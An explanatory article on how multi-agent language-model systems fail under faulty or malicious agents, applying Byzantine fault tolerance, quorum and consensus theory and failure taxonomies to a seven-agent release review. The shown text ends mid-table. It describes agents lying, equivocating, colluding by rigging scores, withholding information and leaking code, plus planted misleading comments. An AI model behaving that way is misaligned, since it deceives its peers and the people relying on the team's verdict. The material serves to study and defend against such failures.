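# How hierarchical, peer-to-peer, pipeline and blackboard multi-agent AI systems fail when one agent is faulty or malicious

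## What are the four architectures, and in what ways can an agent fail?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called *agents*, that work on one task by exchanging messages. Each agent reads messages, reasons and acts with some independence. In most current systems, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does the reasoning. Developers use these systems to write software, search the web, analyse company accounts and solve mathematics problems. Agents can divide a large job, work in parallel and catch one another's mistakes. They can also pass mistakes on, and how far a mistake spreads depends a good deal on which agents exchange messages.

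Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as a tuple (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the communication topology (which agents can send messages to which), and Ω is the orchestration policy, roughly the rules for who acts when and who combines the results. "Architecture" usually means C and Ω together. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, also treat *state* as a separate dimension, meaning where the plans, messages and partial results are stored and who can read or change them. They warn that changing the architecture often changes several of these dimensions at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in security.

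### Seven agents and one software update

Suppose seven agents must decide whether a software update is safe to release, and one of them is faulty or malicious. The agents need to read the code, run tests, look for security holes and check that the release can be undone. Developers could connect them in any of four ways.

| Architecture | Who may send to whom | Who decides | Where state sits | Links among seven agents |
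|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Supervisor to workers, and workers back to the supervisor | The supervisor | Mostly with the supervisor | 6, two-way |
| Peer-to-peer group | Any agent to its neighbours | All of them, by vote or by converging | A separate copy with each agent | Up to 21, two-way |
| Pipeline | Each stage to the next | The last stage | In the work that moves down the chain | 6, one-way |
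| Blackboard | Every agent to and from the board, never directly to another agent | A decider or a vote | On the board | 7, all to the board |

In the hierarchy, one agent is the *supervisor* (also called the orchestrator, manager or hub) and six are its workers. The supervisor splits up the question, assigns the test run to one worker and the security scan to another, and gives a verdict after reading all six reports. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic tool for agent systems, counts this hub-and-spoke design among the most widely used in practice. AppWorld, where a Supervisor Agent works with agents such as a Phone Agent, is one example.

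Bigger hierarchies have several levels. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the general case as a rooted tree, where one agent has no superior and every other agent has exactly one. But the paper also sketches a hierarchy as A → (B ↔ C), where the subordinates talk to each other, and classifies a debate between two agents before a judge as a hierarchy. These are different graphs, so two experiments on "hierarchies" may not be testing the same thing.

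The pipeline is a simpler structure, a directed path. One agent summarises what the update changes, the next reviews the code, the next runs the tests, and so on until the seventh writes the release decision using only what has reached it. Huang and colleagues use MetaGPT as an example. It runs five agents this way, modelled on the staff of a software company with standard operating procedures.

A peer-to-peer group (also called flat, mesh or decentralized) has no central agent. All seven agents study the update, exchange verdicts, revise them and settle on an answer together. Huang and colleagues define the flat structure as one that links every pair of agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) allows sparser graphs, in which an agent hears only from its neighbours, because every link adds another exchange between language models, which costs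 money. Camel is about the smallest possible case, with a "User" agent and an "Assistant" agent that refine an answer back and forth.

In a *blackboard* system, agents communicate only by posting to a shared workspace and reading from it. AI researchers had this idea decades before language models, and Han and Zhang (2025) built a version for language-model agents, LbMAS, in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*. In each round, a control unit reads the board and picks which agents act next. Those agents take the entire board as their prompt and write their output back to it. A critic points out errors, a cleaner deletes useless entries, and a decider ends the run once the board holds enough for an answer. If the decider never ends the run, all agents answer and the system picks the answer most similar to the rest. For the software update, six agents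 would post findings and the seventh would be the decider, while a control unit outside the seven would choose who writes. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) points out that recent blackboards for language models still depend on a control unit, so a design that looks decentralized can contain something close to a supervisor.

### From a crash to a lie

Engineers of distributed systems (programs on several machines that cooperate by sending messages) have long ranked faults by how much a faulty part can do. The mildest is a *crash fault*, in which an agent stops and sends nothing more. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) divide crashes into fail-stop, where the others can tell that the server has halted, and fail-silent, where they can't. If a test runner crashes, its supervisor can start another after a fail-stop crash but keeps waiting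 after a fail-silent one.

In an *omission fault*, all or part of a required message does not arrive, though the sender may be working properly. Losing part of a message is often worse than losing all of it, because what remains can look complete, as when a security report loses its last paragraph. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agent teams more than 29,000 times and interfered with the messages between them. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem, and the figure was 76.2% for messages with missing content. The agents in these runs were working properly and the faults occurred on the path between them, but a receiver cannot tell that.

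An agent can also fail by responding too late. A verdict that arrives after the deadline may be as useless as none, and if a network has no upper limit on delivery time, other agents can't tell a slow agent from a crashed one. These timing faults are easy to produce deliberately. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can pause, suppress or truncate a message, and can delay a model's response.

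A *silent wrong answer* is a plausible but incorrect output that raises no alarm. For example, the test agent might report that every test passed when it had run them on last week's version. Wismüller's university lecture *Distributed Systems* uses an older name for this, a value failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how to simulate it by replacing a correct tool output with a wrong one that is valid in form, so that no ordinary runtime error occurs.

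The worst case is the *Byzantine agent*, which may behave in any way. It can stay silent, lie, or *equivocate*, which means telling different agents different things, such as telling three that the update is fine and the other three that it is broken. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) adds attacks suited to language-model teams, such as giving full marks to fellow conspirators and zero to honest agents when the group scores its answers.

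In *Failure modes in distributed systems*, Videla (2013) ranks faults by severity in nested sets. Byzantine faults include performance (timing) faults, which include omissions, which include crashes. So a design that withstands Byzantine agents also withstands crashed ones, though it usually needs more resources. Videla counts wrong values among the Byzantine classes, so there is no separate class for an agent that is merely mistaken.

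### Honest but wrong

That grouping did little harm when the parts were copies of a database. Two correct copies that receive the same requests in the same order give the same answer, so a copy that gives a different answer is faulty. But two sound language-model agents can read the same update and disagree, so disagreement no longer proves that either is faulty. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour, which these agents lack. This is too broad, because the theory makes that assumption only about sound agents.

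Lee and colleagues deal with this by splitting the Byzantine class into "faulty" agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers through hallucination or limited ability, and "adversarial" agents, which ignore the protocol and behave arbitrarily. They say other agents cannot tell the two apart. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* instead counts a hallucinating agent as honest unless its answers are wildly abnormal.

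The choice of definition changes the number of Byzantine agents. One of Lee and colleagues' experiments has seven agents: four on a strong model, two on a weak one, and one adversary. On the mathematics problems, the weak agents' initial answers were right about a quarter of the time, and the strong agents' about four-fifths. Lee and colleagues count three Byzantine agents, but under the other definition there is probably one. Classical protocols require fewer than a third of the agents to be Byzantine, so this team exceeds the limit if the count is three but not if it is one.

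It seems better to keep the two cases apart. An agent then counts as "honest" if it follows its instructions, even when it makes a mistake and produces a silent wrong answer. Its peers still can't tell a mistake from malice, and they may well make the same mistake. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), on networks of clinical AI agents, warns that agents with similar architectures may hallucinate in similar ways, which undercuts the assumption that faults are independent. If all seven reviewers run on one model, a single misleading line of code could fool them all. This is a *correlated failure*, and a count of malicious agents would not include it.

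### What breaks, where, and what the system loses

The position of a fault matters as much as its kind when judging whether a structure is robust. If a worker in the hierarchy crashes, the supervisor lacks one report, but if the supervisor crashes, no decision is made even though six sound agents are still running. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for attacks: outside content or services, an authorised user, a member agent, and shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or the state store. In the release example, these might be a misleading comment planted in a library the update uses, a developer who slants the request, one of the seven reviewers, or the blackboard itself. An experiment that corrupts one reviewer provides little evidence about attacks from the other three positions.

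Failures also differ in what the system loses. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) uses a distinction introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A *safety* property requires that some bad event never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that some good event eventually happens. At a road junction, safety means that two crossing lights are never green together, and liveness means that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. Lights stuck on red in all directions preserve safety but violate liveness.

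For the seven agents, safety means that they decide nothing wrong, such as approving an update that deletes users' files, and liveness means that they decide something. Gärtner sorts systems by which of the two survives a fault:

| | Liveness survives | Liveness fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety survives** | Masking: users notice nothing | Fail-safe: the system stops without doing harm |
| **Safety fails** | Nonmasking: the system carries on, with some wrong results | No fault tolerance |

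One system can belong in different cells for different faults. The ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was designed to mask the failure of a single component, and to stop in a safe state if two failed in succession. A release team should probably also stop when it can't mask a fault, since an update that ships a day late does less damage than one that destroys data. This is less clear for an urgent security patch, because delaying it can also do serious damage.

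Gärtner also observes that detecting a fault can be enough to preserve safety, while liveness requires correcting it, which is harder. When an agent crashes, the system can stay safe by noticing the missing report and holding the release. A silent wrong answer leaves no such sign, so the system can't rely on detection even to preserve safety.

### How ordinary agents fail

All of these failures can happen without an attacker. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (complete records of what the agents in a team said and did) from seven frameworks working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts closely read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and used what they found to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure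 modes in three categories. MAST's percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures recorded, not of the traces.

| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), resetting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
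| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Few of these failures look like crashes. Repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop, together 28% of the total, mainly threaten liveness. The verification failures threaten safety and closely resemble the software-update example. One team of agents wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, though no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. In another case, the Phone Agent in AppWorld had the required username format but didn't share it, and the Supervisor Agent didn't request it. The logins kept failing, which an outsider might have mistaken for sabotage.

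Three annotators tested the list by labelling 15 traces in rounds of five, revising the definitions as they went. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is strong agreement but on a small sample. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection, and its kappa against the human experts was lower, at 0.77. The teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so the exact shares have probably shifted. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures. As some evidence for this, they raised one framework's task success by 15.6% without changing the model, by adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal.

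MAST does not cover everything either. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a list of 65 failure types and finds that 63% of the failure episodes from GitHub fall into types with no MAST counterpart. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some MAST failure modes, such as lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

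The mix of failures also varies between systems. AppWorld often stopped too early, which Cemri and colleagues tentatively attribute to its star topology and lack of a fixed workflow. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, another simulated software company, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports cases that link failures more directly to structure. In a pipeline, later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier stages had found any real evidence. Among agents that criticised one another's answers, pressure to agree overrode a correct minority.

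## What does Byzantine fault tolerance guarantee, and what does it require?

Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy records what went wrong in particular teams. *Byzantine fault tolerance* is an older field, made up largely of theorems about when a group of computers can reach a common decision even though some members are Byzantine. A system that meets the theorems' conditions withstands every possible pattern of lies, including ones nobody listed in advance. These strict conditions specify how many agents the group needs, which of them must be able to reach one another, and what the group may assume about late messages.

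Research on Byzantine fault tolerance began with computers that had to agree on clock and sensor readings. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) considered processors that read the same sensor, get slightly different values and have to settle on one. If they all work, they can exchange readings and take an average. But a faulty processor can report different readings to different peers, who then compute different averages. Pease and colleagues wanted every honest processor to end up with the same list of everyone's values, in which the entry for each honest processor is the value it holds. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same on every honest processor's list.

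Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story. Generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, and some of them are traitors. (According to Lamport's note on the paper, a colleague suggested finding another name for the problem, because there were Albanians outside Albania.) The 1982 paper reduces the problem to a single commander who sends an order to lieutenants, and sets two conditions:

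- **Agreement:** all honest lieutenants obey the same order.
- **Validity:** if the commander is honest, every honest lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

For the software update, the commander could be the agent that ran the tests, and its "order" would be the test result. If the group can broadcast one agent's value this way, it can broadcast all seven agents' values in turn. Every honest agent then has the same seven verdicts, applies the same rule, such as a majority vote, and reaches the same decision.

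### Why three agents cannot withstand one traitor

Suppose A must tell B and C whether to ship the update or hold it. B and C can then tell each other what A said. One of the three may be a traitor, and the honest agents don't know which.

If A is honest, it tells both B and C to ship. C, the traitor, then tells B that A said to hold. B now has A's order to ship and C's contradictory report. Validity requires B to ship, because A is honest.

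If A is the traitor, it can tell B "ship" and C "hold". C truthfully tells B that A said "hold". B has the same messages as when C was lying, so it can't tell the two situations apart and must again ship. C has a "hold" from A and a report from B that A said "ship", so by the same reasoning it must hold. B and C are both honest but have done different things, which violates agreement.

Pease and colleagues proved that the problem stays unsolvable even with unlimited rounds of discussion. Loosening the goal doesn't help either. Lamport and colleagues showed that if one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal generals cannot even guarantee that they will attack within ten minutes of each other.

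The result extends to larger groups. If six agents could withstand two traitors, three agents could withstand one by each playing the parts of two of the six, because a single traitor would then control only two parts. Since three agents cannot withstand one traitor, no method can let six withstand two. With unsigned messages, a group needs n ≥ 3f + 1 agents to withstand f traitors, which means four agents for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three.

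Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof is in the 1980 paper.

### How four agents do it

With a fourth agent, D, the group can withstand one traitor. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for this case has three steps:

1. A sends its order to B, C and D.
2. B, C and D each forward what they received from A to the other two.
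3. Each of them now has three orders, one direct and two forwarded, and obeys the majority. A missing order counts as "hold", and so does the lack of a majority.

| Traitor | B's three orders | C's three orders | D's three orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (A orders "ship") | ship, ship, anything | ship, ship, anything | Irrelevant | B and C ship |
| A (orders B and C to ship, D to hold) | ship, ship, hold | ship, ship, hold | ship, ship, hold | B, C and D ship |

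When D is the traitor, it controls only one of the three orders that B and C compare. When A is the traitor, B, C and D are honest, so they exchange their orders faithfully and end up with the same set. B cannot tell whether A or D lied, but it still reaches the same decision as the other honest agents.

Each additional traitor requires another round, in which agents relay the reports they received in the previous one. Seven agents need three rounds to withstand two traitors, and the third round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages to broadcast a single agent's verdict. Broadcasting all seven verdicts takes 840 messages in that round, though agents can combine many of these into one. The number of rounds is harder to reduce. Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that any solution that withstands f traitors must allow for messages that pass through f + 1 senders in a row.

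The algorithm also requires a network that delivers every message as its sender wrote it, lets the receiver know who sent it, and lets the receiver detect when an expected message is missing. Lamport and colleagues point out that if messages travel through a switching network, the switches may also be faulty or malicious. The same is true of the software that routes text between language-model agents.

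### What signatures change

Three agents fail because C can misreport what A said. Digital signatures prevent this by having each agent attach to every message a piece of data that only it can produce and that anyone can check. A traitor can still lie about its own findings or refuse to pass a message on, but it can't alter an honest agent's message without detection.

Suppose again that A is the traitor and sends a signed "ship" to B and a signed "hold" to C. When B and C exchange these orders, each sees two contradictory orders signed by A, so both know that A is a traitor. Both then apply the same fixed rule, such as holding when orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, one agent can broadcast to a group of any size despite any number of traitors.

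This still takes f + 1 rounds, because a traitor could produce a second signed order at the last moment and send it to only one agent. So the later an order arrives, the more signatures the algorithm requires it to carry. Once f + 1 different agents have signed an order, at least one of them is honest and has already sent it to everyone else.

"Any number of traitors" applies to a broadcast by one sender, and doesn't mean that a group with a traitorous majority can make a sensible joint decision. If four of the seven reviewers are traitors, signed broadcasts still give the three honest reviewers identical lists of seven verdicts, but the four traitors can decide the outcome of a majority vote. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives the requirement with signatures as 2f + 1 agents to withstand f traitors, which is the minimum for honest agents to outnumber traitors in a vote. Seven agents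 could then withstand three traitors instead of two.

A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. An attacker who has taken over a reviewer can sign false reports with the reviewer's valid key.

### How many routes the agents need

The discussion so far has assumed that every agent can write directly to every other, which is true of a fully linked peer-to-peer group but not of the other three architectures. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, showed that with unsigned messages, a group can reach agreement if and only if f is less than a third of the number of agents and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network in two. It also equals the number of routes, with no intermediate agent in common, that are sure to exist between any two agents, so the second condition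 requires at least 2f + 1 such routes.

Suppose an honest sender sends one copy of its message along each of 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediate agents. Then f traitors can spoil at most f copies. At least f + 1 true copies arrive, and the receiver can safely accept any value that arrives f + 1 times. With only 2f routes, the receiver might get f true copies and f matching false ones, and couldn't tell which value was true.

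Byzantine fault tolerance requires enough routes between agents as well as enough agents. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) gives the example of four agents, X, U, Y and W, connected in a ring in that order. Four agents are enough for one traitor, but if U is the traitor, it can filter what passes through it so that X and Y always see different values. X and Y can communicate only through U and W, and they cannot work out which of the two to believe.

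The table shows Dolev's condition applied to the software-update team, under the assumptions that the blackboard could also be a traitor and that pipeline stages can send messages backwards as well as forwards.

| Seven agents, unsigned messages | Separate routes between the worst-connected pair | Traitors it can withstand in any position |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with one supervisor and six workers | 1 | 0 |
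| Pipeline | 1 | 0 |
| Blackboard | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0 |
| Peer-to-peer group with every pair linked | 6 | 2 |

Dolev remarks that in a tree, almost any faulty processor can prevent agreement. Chains and stars are trees, and so are the larger hierarchies that Huang and colleagues describe. A structure with a zero in the table can still be useful, but its designer has to trust particular agents. If the supervisor is honest, a lying worker can't make the others disagree, because the supervisor can send everyone the same list of reports. If the supervisor is the traitor, it can tell three workers that the team voted to ship and the other three that it voted to hold, and the workers can't compare what they were told. A board that shows every reader the same entries prevents this equivocation, but the designer has to trust the board.

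Dolev's condition applies to two-way links, but real pipelines usually run one way. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2012) notes that with one-way links a group still needs 3f + 1 agents, but the connectivity condition is no longer necessary. Dropping that condition doesn't make a pipeline fault-tolerant, because the seventh stage receives the first stage's findings only through the stages in between, and a traitor among them can replace those findings with its own.

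Signatures reduce the number of links a group needs. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signed messages, it is enough for the honest agents to be connected to one another, either directly or through other honest agents. A hierarchy with a traitorous supervisor doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because its six workers have no links to one another. Signatures still help there, because the supervisor can suppress a worker's signed report but can't rewrite it.

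### When there is no deadline

An agent can detect a missing message only if there is a deadline for its arrival. According to Lamport and colleagues, this requires a known maximum time for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that stay roughly synchronized. Few networks can guarantee these conditions, and a language model may take anywhere from seconds to many minutes to reply.

An *asynchronous* system has no limit on delays and no shared clock. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the group ever decides in such a system if even one member might crash. This holds even if no member lies and every message eventually arrives.

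Their proof concerns a group that must choose between 0 and 1. A state of the system is *bivalent* if either outcome is still possible. The proof has two parts:

1. **Some starting state is bivalent.** Suppose none is. Some sets of initial votes then lead to 0 and others to 1. Go from one set to another by changing a single vote at a time. At some point the outcome must flip because one process, P, changed its vote. But P might crash before it sends anything. The others would then have no way to know how P had voted, so they would reach the same outcome in both cases, which is a contradiction.
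2. **The system can always stay bivalent.** Take any message that is waiting for delivery. Fischer and colleagues show that some order of events delivers it and leaves both outcomes open. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point hang on a single step by one process. If that process fell silent just then, the others could not find out which way it had gone, yet they would still have to decide without it.

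An unlucky order of events can repeat the second part forever, so the group never decides even though every message arrives and no process crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because a protocol that must be able to continue without a silent member can't wait for one that is only slow.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that such runs are common. Fischer and colleagues suggest ways around it, such as making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring only that the group decides with probability 1. Rabin's *Byzantine Generals* takes the second approach, with a randomized protocol that reaches agreement in a small expected number of rounds, even in an asynchronous system. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies systems between synchronous and asynchronous, where delays have a limit but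 the protocol may not know it, or the limit may hold only after some unknown time.

Most practical protocols need timing assumptions only for liveness, the guarantee that the agents eventually decide. If the network delays or loses messages, the release team may have to wait, but it won't end up with some agents shipping the update while others hold it.

### Quorums

A group that can't wait for every member to respond needs a rule for how many responses are enough. This number is the *quorum*. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, derive it from two requirements.

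To tolerate f faulty agents, a group of n must be able to proceed without f of its members, because the faulty ones may be silent. A quorum can therefore have at most n − f members. Any two quorums must also have an honest agent in common, or the group could make two contradictory decisions. Two quorums of n − f agents may share only n − 2f members, and up to f of those may be faulty, since the agents that did not respond may have been honest but slow. This leaves as few as n − 3f honest agents in common, and there must be at least one, so n ≥ 3f + 1. The bound applies here even with signed messages, because signatures don't help anyone tell a slow agent from a malicious one that stays silent.

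In a group of exactly 3f + 1 agents, a quorum is 2f + 1. Any two quorums have 4f + 2 places in total, but there are only 3f + 1 agents, so at least f + 1 agents belong to both. At most f of these are faulty or malicious, so at least one is honest.

A group of seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones (f = 2). A quorum is five agents, and any two quorums share at least three. Suppose agents 1 to 5 appeared to vote for shipping an update and agents 3 to 7 for holding it. Agents 3, 4 and 5 would have voted both ways. At most two of them can be faulty, so at least one honest agent would have voted both ways, which honest agents never do. The group therefore can't reach both decisions.

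With seven agents and two traitors, only a quorum of five works. Two groups of four may share only one agent, and that agent could be a traitor who votes both ways. With a quorum of six, two traitors could block every decision by staying silent.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The best-known protocol built on these quorums is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed for networks like the internet. A 2020 review of the paper calls it the grandfather of most later protocols of this kind, including some that run blockchains. PBFT keeps several copies of a service, called *replicas*, in step by making sure that they all carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica is the leader and the others are backups. With seven replicas, it works as follows:

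1. **Request.** A client sends a request to the leader.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request a number, say 12, and sends this proposal to the six backups.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup checks that it hasn't already accepted a different request as number 12 from this leader. If it hasn't, it tells all the other replicas that it accepts. A replica that has the leader's proposal and four matching acceptances has the support of a quorum of five.
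4. **Commit.** That replica tells all the others that it has seen a quorum. Once it has five such messages, including its own, it carries out the request, after any with lower numbers.
5. **Reply.** The replicas send their results to the client, which accepts a result when three of them match, because at most two replicas are lying.

The prepare vote stops a lying leader from getting two different requests accepted as number 12, because the two quorums would share an honest replica, which wouldn't accept both. But a replica that has received five acceptances can't tell whether the others have received them too. If the leader failed then, its successor might give number 12 to another request. After the commit vote, a quorum of replicas has confirmed that a quorum accepted the request, so the request keeps its number even if the leader changes.

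A leader can also block progress by doing nothing, so each backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the request isn't carried out in time, the backup calls for a new leader and sends the others proof of the requests it has prepared. Leadership passes to the next replica in a fixed order. The new leader collects these messages from a quorum of five, including itself. Any request committed under the old leader also had a quorum behind it, so at least one honest replica belongs to both quorums and reports the request. The new leader must propose it again under the same number, and the backups check that it does.

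Two traitors can't force a change of leader, because at least three replicas must call for one. Since the leadership rotates, there are never more than two bad leaders in a row. If a new leader also fails to get anything done, the replicas wait twice as long before trying the next one, so the wait eventually exceeds any delay that doesn't keep growing.

This protection does not have to slow a system down much. Castro and Liskov built a file system on PBFT, and in their 1999 tests it was only 3% slower than a standard one with no replicas. The 2002 paper reports results between 2% faster and 24% slower, with four and seven replicas. It also adds a way to restore replicas every few minutes, even if nobody suspects a fault. The limit of f faults then applies to each short period instead of the system's whole lifetime, which matters if an attacker can take over one replica after another.

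PBFT does not keep data secret, however. Every replica sees the data it works on, so a single malicious replica can leak it. In the release example, a corrupted reviewer could send the unreleased code to an attacker even if the other six reviewers voted correctly.

### If agents only crash

Many systems use protocols that need fewer resources but assume that no server sends false information. Paxos was an early one. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft as an equally efficient alternative that is easier to understand. In Raft, the servers elect a leader, which adds entries to a log and copies them to the others. The system should keep working as long as a majority of the servers are up, according to Jalan's summary of the Raft paper.

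If servers can crash but never send false messages, a majority quorum is enough, because any two majorities share at least one server, which can carry a decision forward. Tolerating f crashes therefore requires only 2f + 1 servers. With seven servers, a majority quorum of four survives three crashes, whereas PBFT needs a quorum of five and tolerates two Byzantine faults.

The saving depends on every agent being honest. Suppose a lying leader tells three of its followers that entry 12 is "ship" and the other three that it is "hold". Each group of three forms a majority of the seven agents when the leader is included, so both decisions appear to have enough support. Castro and Liskov warn that a protocol designed for crashes may give wrong results if a single component breaks this assumption. Raft would suit a release team whose agents might lose their connection, but it cannot handle a reviewer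 that hallucinates or takes orders from an attacker.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

All these protocols guarantee that the honest agents agree, but not that their decision is correct. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem guarantees only that all the processors use the same ones. They also wanted to stop a few traitors from pushing the honest generals into a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. Instead, they argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the honest generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad.

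This is reasonable if the generals are choosing between two defensible plans, but whether an update deletes users' files is a question of fact. Suppose that it does, that one of the seven reviewers is a traitor, and that a misleading comment in the code fools three of the honest ones. The vote is four to three for shipping, so the team ships the harmful update. The protocol's guarantees still hold, since one traitor is within the limit of two and every honest agent has the same list and reaches the same decision.

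PBFT has the same gap. Its votes prevent a bad leader from sending different values to different replicas, but Castro and Liskov note that the leader could send the same incorrect value to all of them. The replicas would then need their own way to check it. One remedy is for the leader to collect values from 2f + 1 replicas and for every replica to take the median. If two of five clock readings are false, the median still falls within the range of the honest readings. A yes-or-no verdict has less room for error because the median of five votes is the majority, so two lies and one honest mistake are enough to make the result wrong.

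The limit f also has to cover every faulty agent, whatever the cause, which is hard to ensure when agents fail together. Suppose each of the seven agents has a 10% chance of being faulty. If their faults are independent, the chance that three or more are faulty is about 2.6%. If they all share the same weakness and fail at once, that chance is 10%, so seven agents are no safer than one. Castro and Liskov therefore see little benefit in replication when failures are strongly correlated, and they recommend running different software under different administrators. This has limits too, because programmers who work separately tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places, according to the 2020 review.

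Lamport and colleagues recommended using several separate sources for an important input. In their example, a missile defence system needs more than one radar as well as more than one computer. Seven agents that all read the same test log have only one source, and no voting protocol can correct a wrong entry in that log.

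## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

Language-model agents write their output from the messages they receive, so a sound agent that reads a false claim may accept it, build on it and pass it on. One wrong agent can therefore make six others wrong, even if those six follow their instructions. Byzantine fault tolerance, by contrast, divides agents into honest and faulty ones and assumes that honest agents stay honest no matter how many false messages they receive.

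*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of an error between agents as an infection. It tracks a single false claim that starts with one agent, such as "this update does not touch users' files". An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. For example, a reviewer has adopted the claim if it skips the file-deletion tests because another agent reported that no files were affected, even if its review never mentions files. An agent that quotes the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it.

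The model runs in rounds, and sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. Two numbers control how this changes:

- **β, the transmission probability**, is the chance that one agent that holds the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in the next round.
- **δ, the decay rate**, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, because it forgets it, notices the mistake or checks an outside source.

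The update equation is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim but now picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads. If β is 0.1 and a supervisor reads two workers that have both adopted the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With six such workers the figure is 47%.

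*Coverage* is the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents. Xie and colleagues define a false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

### When an error grows

At the start, hardly any agent holds the claim, so every sᵢ is small. The factor (1 − sᵢ) is then close to 1, and the bracket is close to a simple sum:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t)

How fast the sum grows depends on who reads whom. Mathematicians record this in an *adjacency matrix* A, a grid with a 1 where agent i reads agent j and a 0 everywhere else. The *spectral radius* of the matrix, ρ(A), is the size of its largest eigenvalue. In words, it is the factor by which the number of routes through the network multiplies with each extra step, once the routes are long. Each round therefore multiplies the error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). This is greater than 1, and the error grows, if

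βρ(A) > δ

In a hierarchy of seven agents, the supervisor can pass a false claim to six workers, and each worker can send it back. The number of routes the claim can take therefore grows sixfold every two steps, or by a factor of √6 ≈ 2.45 per step. In a fully linked peer-to-peer group of the same size, each agent can pass the claim to six others, so the number of routes grows sixfold at every step. In a one-way pipeline of seven agents, the claim can travel at most six steps, so there are no routes longer than that.

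| Seven agents | Spectral radius | β above which an error grows, if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
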